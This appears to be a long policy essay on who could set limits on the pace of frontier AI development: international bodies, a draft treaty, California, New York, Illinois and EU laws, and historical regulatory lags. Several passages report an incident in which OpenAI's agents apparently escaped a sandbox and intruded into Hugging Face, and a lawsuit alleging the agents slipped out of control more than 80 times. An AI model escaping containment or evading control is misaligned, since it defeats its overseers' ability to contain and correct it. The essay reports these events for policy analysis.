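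Parallel restraint can be quick. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. They had no treaty and no inspections. But both were giving up weapons that mattered less as the Cold War ended, and AI is not losing importance in that way.

The United States could test the approach by imposing a 60-day waiting period on its own companies and inviting China to do the same. If Beijing refused, the total delay would be about four months by Gould and Bostock's estimate, and less if Washington then dropped the rule. If Beijing accepted, the two countries would have their first shared limit on the pace of AI, though each would still need a way to verify that the other was complying.

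## The case for an international body

A bargain between the United States and China would leave nearly four-fifths of the world's people without a say in a risk they would share. Supporters of an international body argue that it is unfair for the countries profiting most from frontier AI to decide how much danger everyone else accepts. Those countries' stake in the profits is also a reason to expect them to make bad decisions.

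Suppose that faster development would bring the world $1 trillion in benefits and a 1% risk of $200 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $2 trillion, so the world as a whole should decline. But if the United States received half of the benefits and suffered 4% of the damage, in line with its share of the world's population, it would gain $500 billion and expect to lose $80 billion, which would give it an incentive to proceed. Including China, with 17% of the population, would not remove that incentive. If the two countries together received 90% of the benefits, they would gain $900 billion and expect to lose $420 billion. The incentive would be weaker if the damage fell mainly on rich countries, which depend most on computers, but two governments would still be deciding how much risk about 190 other countries should bear.

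Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the world's chemical weapons inspectorate, cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as precedents in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). These precedents differ in inspection powers, which matter for pacing. Nuclear inspectors have a legal right to enter the sites that most countries declare, while the World Health Organization can't send investigators into a country that refuses them. Most international bodies that deal with AI have even less power than the WHO.

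### What the existing bodies can decide

Several forums discussed AI in the summer of 2026, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The table compares the main ones and adds the UN Security Council and the network of national AI safety institutes.

| Body | Members | Includes the US and China? | Most it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
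| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Not a body of governments | Publish findings |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Both | Hold discussions |
| UN Security Council | 15 countries | Both, with vetoes | Bind every UN member |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, plus the EU | US only | Issue joint declarations |
| Safety institute network | National testing offices | US only | Run joint tests, share methods |
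| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories | China only | Run cooperation projects |

The UN's scientific panel, led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published a preliminary report on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) called it the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI and promised a comprehensive report in 2027. Bengio and Ressa left out policy recommendations because they thought including them would politicise the evidence. The panel can therefore warn the host of an agreement that risks are growing, but it won't propose a limit.

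The panel's timetable is also slow for such a fast-moving technology. For this reason, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had suggested dividing the work between a UN process lasting several years, which would win governments' acceptance, and a separate group of independent scientists, which would report every year on the most advanced systems. The panel has since shown that it can respond between reports. In September it warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

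The Global Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva on 6–7 July. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. This complicates the argument from legitimacy, because the most representative body available might well choose to speed AI up.

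Poorer countries might still accept slower progress at the frontier in return for better access to existing models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty included a similar trade, in which countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. But the Dialogue has little time to negotiate such a trade, because its mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. The United States also took part in the Geneva meeting only at working level.

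The Security Council is the only body in the table that could impose a limit. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, briefed it on 23 September. In 2004 the council ordered every country to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, and countries didn't have to ratify a treaty for the order to apply. If Washington and Beijing agreed on an AI limit, the council could impose it on other countries in the same way. It is less useful as a substitute for that agreement, because either government can veto a resolution.

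### The G7 and the safety institutes

At the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 15–17 June, leaders had a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, and discussed how to share information about AI incidents. They did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for companies to report how they manage risks, although officials had updated it in May.

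The G7 works by consensus, so the United States can block anything it dislikes. The G7 also excludes China, but that matters less for the second step of Amodei's plan, coordination among companies in democratic countries. Its members include the home governments of nearly all the frontier companies outside China, and it is probably the best existing forum for that step if a future US president wants one.

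The safety institutes have the technical staff that the diplomatic forums lack. Their network began in 2024 with ten members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members compare ways of testing models, but they can't block a release or demand access to a company. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration kept US labs from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, as Reuters reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). One government could therefore deny a well-equipped foreign tester early access to most frontier models. The network could supply an international inspectorate with people and methods, but it would need a treaty guaranteeing access to become one itself.

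### China's organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai, the organization's likely headquarters. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. At the same conference, China's planning commission released an action plan covering eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance.

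Experts at a meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that no Western countries and few African ones had signed. They thought the organisation was more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Some suggested that China helps other countries less through diplomacy than by releasing open models, which spreads advanced AI instead of slowing it.

The case for the organisation is that Beijing might accept rules from a body it had founded more readily than from a Western one. But Washington has its own group, Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by late June and aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. The experts worried that the two groups would deepen the division between American and Chinese camps. Neither group has a mandate to limit the pace of AI, and China's organisation would need American members before it could host a pacing agreement.

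### Calls for something new

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, organised by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. The leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene countries "when capability thresholds are crossed". These functions cover three of a host's five jobs (convening, setting limits and verifying) but not enforcement.

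Support for an institution looked weaker seven weeks later, when President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris. Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed a declaration there on 9 November. Five of the governments had also signed the September call. But Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

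The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The text indeed has no penalties, but the companies did promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Any pacing agreement would need this ability. The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format, which would help countries recognise the same threshold. Britain wants to take international standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). That would bring in the United States and China, though the G20 also needs consensus.

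Between the two meetings, on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for a body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents. They wanted developers to initially isolate advanced models from outside networks, under independent oversight, without waiting for governments to agree on a formal system. Fortune (2024) reported that scientists who signed an earlier letter had instead wanted national authorities to cooperate first and an international body to follow in the long term.

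Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. If he is right, the case for slowing down is weaker, but the case for containment standards is just as strong, since such standards prevent engineering failures. The proposed body would make AI testing safer, and a registry would give a host useful evidence, but neither would limit how fast companies build new models.

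### An atomic energy agency for AI

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries declare their nuclear material to the agency, whose inspectors count it and install seals and cameras. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's 35-member board can report it to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in February 2006 by 27 votes to 3. The board decides most questions by majority, so no country can block a finding by itself.

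But the agency can't punish anyone. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002, left the nuclear treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agency would have the same weakness, and the consequences would probably follow an expulsion much sooner.

The IAEA also inspects the wrong countries for this purpose. Its full inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency on the same terms could inspect every large data centre in Brazil but only those American ones that the United States chose to open. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because its inspection rules are the same for every member. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of another's site, and the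 inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it. No country has ever requested one, so the rule is untested.

### The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The most detailed proposal for a new body is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want to halt the most advanced AI work, potentially for decades, until researchers know how to control superintelligence. The institute's earlier *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists international legitimacy as an advantage of such a halt and the difficulty of implementing it as a drawback.

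Any country could join the draft agreement, but an executive council would govern it. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would run the system day to day, and either country could veto that body's decisions. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips, which gives them a strong reason to join.

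The draft limits training by the number of computing operations a run uses. Runs below 10^22 operations would need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would have to disclose their code and data to the technical body, use only approved techniques and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs would be illegal. The 10^24 ceiling is a hundredth of the level at which President Biden's order required companies to report their training runs, and below the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

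To make the limits enforceable, countries would have 120 days to move almost all large clusters of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. A cluster counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at full speed need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

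The draft also bans research that would make frontier AI more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could do with 10^22 operations what had taken 10^24 a little over four years earlier, without needing anyone's approval. Checking what researchers are working on is harder than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including rewards for whistleblowers and auditors who work full-time inside the companies.

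The same institutions could either halt AI development or pace it. If the council kept a ceiling on training but dropped the research ban, models would still improve as algorithms improved, but more slowly than they do with ever larger training runs. The council could also raise the ceiling on a fixed schedule.

The draft's best feature for a pacing agreement is how quickly its limits can change. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general could lower a training threshold immediately. The change would last 30 days and then need the council's approval. This is much faster than amending a treaty, and it leaves the final decision with governments.

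The consensus rule is more of a problem because the council approves short-notice inspections, so China could apparently block an inspection in China, and the United States could block one in Texas. Each could still gather its own intelligence, as the draft encourages. But the chemical weapons rule is better because a suspected country can't block an inspection alone.

The draft also does little to address the argument from legitimacy, since it gives control to the two countries with the most to gain from AI. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects real power and keeps the agreement flexible. They are probably right that a council with 20 veto-holding members would never change a threshold in time. But the council could add a few countries without frontier companies and let a majority approve inspections and tighter limits, while still requiring both the US and China to agree before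 loosening a limit. The two powers would resist this, but it would reduce the bias towards taking risks on everyone else's behalf.

The plan may also be going out of date. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it would work if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that once companies had trained models able to automate much of AI research, limits on training would not be enough, and inspectors would also have to control how companies ran existing models. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by June 2026, so a new version of the draft would probably need those controls from the start.

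### A citizens' assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, would involve the public directly. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they argue that the companies and the two governments are each in an assurance game rather than a true prisoner's dilemma. They call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

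Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 4 to each party and winning the race alone is worth 3, with the other payoffs as in the earlier table. If a party thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it can expect 1 + 3*p* from slowing and 2 + *p* from racing. Slowing is better whenever *p* is above one half, so each party needs only enough assurance to believe that the other will probably comply.

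Landemore and Tang think this belief requires verification and a witness whom every party trusts. Evaluators whom a company hires to judge it against its own thresholds can't reassure a rival government. They therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and national governments. Organisers usually choose an assembly's members by lottery, so that the members resemble the population, and give them time to hear experts and deliberate.

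The idea suits the question of how much risk is acceptable, because that question is not purely technical. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters approved the change the next year. But the Irish parliament had created the assembly and acted on its advice. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them.

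A global assembly would depend even more on governments that had not asked for its opinion. Organisers would also struggle to select members by a free lottery in China, and an assembly without Chinese members would not reassure anyone about China. A global assembly could advise an agency on how much risk to allow, but it couldn't inspect a data centre or enforce a limit.

### An international agency as a host

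The strongest candidate is a new agency with a technical body like the one in the Scher draft, the chemical weapons treaty's rule on inspections, and both the United States and China on its council. Its rating in the table assumes that both countries have joined.

| Job | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Convene the parties | Strong | Open to every country, including those without frontier companies |
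| Set limits | Partial | Expert staff would propose them, but Washington or Beijing could refuse |
| Verify | Partial to strong | Inspectors from both sides could count chips on site, but research is harder to check |
| Enforce | Partial | Strong against small countries, weak against the two largest |
| Revise the limits | Strong | The director-general could tighten them at once for 30 days |

The agency would be better than Washington at bringing countries together and revising the agreement, but it would have serious trouble enforcing it. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the other members could impose sanctions but probably couldn't force it to comply. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. If the agency's members did this together, an excluded American company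 would lose many of its customers. Exclusion would have less effect on a government that wanted frontier AI for its armed forces.

The ratings also apply only if both countries join, and getting them to join is the main obstacle. Trump rejects any international scheme to govern AI, and Xi has not asked for inspectors.

Even willing governments might take too long. In September 2025, Nobel laureates, former ministers and AI researchers called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026 (Transformer, *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*). Governments had not agreed on any by the start of December 2026. Scher and colleagues would therefore build up to their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. The Paris Declaration is a modest start on that first stage. A new agency could save more time by taking over the safety institutes'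 staff and test methods, but its inspectors would still need permission to enter American and Chinese data centres.

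## US states and the European Union as substitutes for federal action

Unlike an international agency, US states and the European Union can bind frontier companies without waiting for the US federal government, and California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all passed laws that do so. Parekh notes that Dario Amodei intends the principles in his November outline to apply to state and foreign laws as well as federal ones.

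None of the four laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. They make companies disclose how they manage risk, report incidents and, in Illinois, hire outside auditors. In December 2026 California legislators introduced bills that would limit the pace directly, but these are not yet law.

### How long the four laws took

The response lag in this table runs from a law's formal proposal to the day companies first had to comply.

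| Law | Proposed | Final approval | Duties begin | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Before the Senate vote of 22 May 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, audits a year later | Over 7 months |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | 2 August 2025, fines a year later | 51 months, or 63 to the first fines |

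California's lag depends on which bill we count from. Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, previously a narrower bill, on 9 July 2025 to cover the largest developers' safety practices (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The first binding duty took effect less than six months later. But Wiener had introduced a stronger bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The lag is nearly 23 months if we count from the introduction of SB 1047.

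New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. They also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois's SB 315 passed most easily, by 52 votes to 5 in the senate and 110 to 0 in the house, according to NBC News figures carried by the website anintent.

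The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament proposed duties for them in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made them famous. The duties began about 26 months later, a shorter lag than if counted from the 2021 proposal. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU has since postponed the act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI by at least 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The amendment did not change the rules for general-purpose models. It took about seven months from proposal to adoption, so the EU can revise its rules fairly quickly when it wants to.

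A willing state can evidently legislate in about a year, which is fast enough to matter for pacing, but only the weaker bills became law. California's SB 1047 and the original version of New York's RAISE Act would both have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Governor Hochul's amendments removed the rule from the RAISE Act.

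### What companies must do

The main duties in the three state laws apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's rules apply to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, with extra duties for the most capable models.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, send the state assessments of the risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
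| RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, pay for a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Document the model. For the most capable: test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

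SB 53 sets no safety standard. According to a California State Assembly legislative analysis, developers need only describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company that published a reckless framework and followed it would comply. The Illinois auditors will check whether a company keeps its commitments, which is an improvement, but the company still chooses what to commit to.

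The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends disclosure laws as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That was a good argument in 2025, when nobody knew which rules to write, but it is weaker now that several groups have proposed specific limits. A disclosure law also can't slow a company that is willing to disclose how fast it is moving.

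The EU has the strongest powers of the four. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order companies to reduce risks (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn. But the AI Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the market, while recursive self-improvement would involve models that a company keeps for its own researchers. SB 53 covers internal use, but only by requiring reports.

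The penalties differ even more than the duties. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 3% of revenue, while a $1 million fine in California would be 0.002%. No frontier company would give up a month's lead to avoid a $1 million fine. A state that wanted to limit the pace of AI development would need much larger fines or a court order.

### The incident that California's law missed

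OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face was the first serious test of California's SB 53, and the law did not apply. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local). The law covers a short list of incidents, mostly ones that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Even a reportable incident would not have become public at once, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the state's first summary of them is due in 2027 (CalMatters, 2025).

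Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Wiener thinks SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill did require yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but in August the company asked California to toughen SB 53 (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

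California then turned to much older laws. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that it answered his subpoenas mainly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If this is accurate, even subpoena power didn't let California find out promptly what had happened inside a company based in the state.

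Four days earlier, four nonprofits had asked a San Francisco court to order Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further development (LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)). A judge who agreed could impose a pause faster than any legislature. But the companies would appeal immediately, and a higher court would probably suspend such a sweeping order. Courts are also badly suited to adjusting a limit every few months as models change.

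### California's bills to limit the pace

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would apply to any company that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two limits that would start on 1 April 2027:

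1. A company could use no more than a set share of its compute for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
2. For a set period after finishing a frontier model, a company could test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research.

These are close to the second and third methods that the AI Futures Project proposed, and the second is Amodei's speed limit. Companies would report each month how they divided their compute, the reports would be independently verified, and the Office of Emergency Services could adjust the limits (Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*). SB 27 would therefore let a state set, check and revise limits, three of a host's jobs that no American government does now.

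Lifland and colleagues think the bill could meaningfully slow AI development. They are not neutral, because they have advised one of its sponsors, but Zvi Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion in *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He adds that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he would have feared that officials would apply it badly. Some researchers at OpenAI also support it, although one who posts as Roon worries about capping shares of compute.

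A second bill, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, would add embedded evaluators and stronger enforcement to SB 53. Other senators proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

If SB 27 passed on schedule, its lag would be under four months. This would be very unusual, because California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, and an earlier date usually requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. A new governor, who takes office in January, would also have to sign it.

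A state limit on the pace of AI development would solve the companies' antitrust problem. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that restricted raisin sales to keep prices up, because the Sherman Act does not prohibit states from limiting competition. Companies should have the same protection for a slowdown that California ordered and actively supervised.

### Reaching companies elsewhere

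California has direct authority over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta because they are based there. The other governments rely mainly on controlling access to their markets. The AI Act applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market, so a Chinese developer that sells a model in Germany must comply. State lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring calls the three states' laws "essentially a national framework" in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

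Conditions on market access would work especially well for limiting pace, because an AI company can't sensibly train the same model slowly for Europe and quickly for everyone else. A carmaker, by contrast, can build a cleaner car for California and a dirtier one for Texas. If a government made slower training a condition of sale, a company that wanted the market would have to slow down everywhere. The Supreme Court allowed a similar condition in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms are in other states.

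A company can also leave a market to avoid its rules. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-reading Llama models from the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules. A company that earned $10 billion a year in Europe would accept a limit that cost it $2 billion a year, but might well leave Europe to avoid one that made it lose the lead in the AI race. Giving up California as well would be much harder, since the company would have to move staff and offices. Neither the EU nor US states can use market access to influence a Chinese developer that sells only in China.

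### The preemption fight

Congress could undo all three state laws by preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

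The order cannot repeal state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). This is largely right, because an agency can override state law only with power that Congress has given it. The Justice Department can still sue, and a lawsuit could delay a law like SB 27 for longer than the law took to pass.

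Federal legislation is the bigger threat to state action. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would impose federal duties on large developers, including audits twice a year, but would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). SB 27 fits that description. Because Amodei wants to gain only an extra year or two, a three-year ban could outlast the period in which a state limit would be most useful.

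House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By early December nobody had formally introduced it (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, and in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though a federal standard is possible. Amodei wants a federal law that leaves states free to go further, but Trump can veto it. Democrats can block a law that restricts the states, so the state laws will most likely stay in force in 2027.

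Congress can't preempt EU law, but the US government can pressure the EU. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

### Few experts and nothing to offer Beijing

California sends its incident reports to an agency that mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, which has experience supervising banks. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, whose work covered much more than frontier models.

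The most detailed outside account in the Hugging Face investigation came from two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, because OpenAI chose to let them in. According to Mission Local, they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. A state enforcing a compute cap would need its own staff who could distinguish a training run from customer traffic. AB 1 would create a centre for frontier AI in California, but the centre would have to compete with the companies for the same small pool of people while paying state salaries.

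States also can't bargain with China. The US Constitution bars them from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for agreements with foreign powers. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law against buying from companies that did business with Burma, partly because it weakened the president's bargaining position. States can still coordinate informally with foreign governments. California linked its carbon market with Quebec's in 2014, and a federal judge rejected the first Trump administration's challenge to the link in 2020. But California can't offer Beijing access to chips, and it has no satellites or spies to check what Chinese developers are doing.

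The EU can sign treaties, but it has few frontier developers to restrain, and the Dutch government decides on export licences for the chipmaking machines that China most wants. If California or the EU acted alone to slow American companies, China would benefit without giving anything in return. The strongest counterargument is that a California limit on the pace of AI development would partly meet the Chinese state broadcaster's condition that American rules first bind American companies, although only Washington could then ask for something in exchange.

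## How fast governments acted on earlier technologies

If California passes SB 27 on schedule, it will have gone from a bill to a limit on AI research in under four months. Governments have taken anything from one day to several decades to act on earlier technologies and crises. The figure depends heavily on where the count starts, so it helps to measure three response lags separately:

1. First use to rule: the time from a technology's first working use to the first lasting, binding rule on it.
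2. Harm to rule: the time from the first harm that the public could see to a rule meant to prevent more of it.
3. Crisis to emergency measure: the time from the start of an acute crisis to the government's first major step to contain it.

The table applies them to ten cases. Each lag ends when a government adopted the measure, although people often had longer to comply.

| Case | First use to rule | Harm to rule | Crisis to emergency measure | Main influences on speed |
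|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, US | 22 years | Nearly 18 years | – | Little demand for rules until the industry wanted them |
| Atomic bomb, US | 12 months | 12 months | – | Draft at hand, no private owners |
| Recombinant DNA, US | About 3 years | No harm | – | Scientists asked for rules, one main funder |
| Sulfanilamide, US | – | 8 months | A few days | Visible deaths, bill already written |
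| Thalidomide, US | – | 10 months | – | Visible injuries, bill already written |
| Gene-edited babies, China | Rule came first | 25 months | 3 days | One scientist, no industry behind him |
| Social media, Britain | Nearly 20 years | No agreed date | – | Gradual harm, powerful companies |
| Bank crisis of 2008, US | – | 22 months | 1 day | Existing central bank powers |
| Stock market "flash crash" of 2010, US | – | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | Existing regulator, narrow rule |
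| Covid-19, US | – | – | 31 days | Existing powers, poor information |

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by general AI models, separates the time it takes to observe a problem from the time institutions then take to respond. The second and third lags leave out most of the observation time because they start from events that everyone could see. Using them as a comparison for AI therefore makes governments look too fast, since the first signs of trouble with AI may appear inside a company.

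### Drug laws after mass poisonings

In September 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The solvent, a toxic chemical related to antifreeze that the company had not tested, killed more than 100 people, many of them children. President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after doctors reported the first deaths. The act required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

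Those eight months came at the end of a five-year effort. Reformers had introduced a bill in 1933. By 1937 the two sides had settled most of their arguments, but Congress had stalled, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) credits the public outcry with getting the bill passed and reshaping its rules on drugs.

The recall was much faster because the FDA already existed. It assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered 234 of the 240 gallons the company had distributed. But it could legally seize the drug only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no legal case. California had a similar problem in 2026, when the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside SB 53's definition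 of a reportable incident.

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. Its German maker withdrew it in November 1961, and President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962.

Congress again had a bill at hand. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices. His bill became a law requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked, which had little to do with why thalidomide was dangerous. An AI disaster would probably also help whichever bill was closest to passing, even if that bill addressed a different risk. That is a good reason to draft a workable pacing law before anyone needs it.

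### The atomic bomb and the aeroplane

Officials also had a draft law ready for controlling atomic energy. A committee advising President Truman ordered work on it in June 1945, two months before the United States bombed Hiroshima. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the draft reached Truman shortly after the war ended, and by early October he was asking Congress to pass it quickly.

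Many of the project's scientists objected to the bill, and critics thought it gave the military too much power. Truman dropped it, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement in December. In a letter to McMahon, Truman (1946) urged Congress to act "with utmost speed". He signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, five days before the first anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima.

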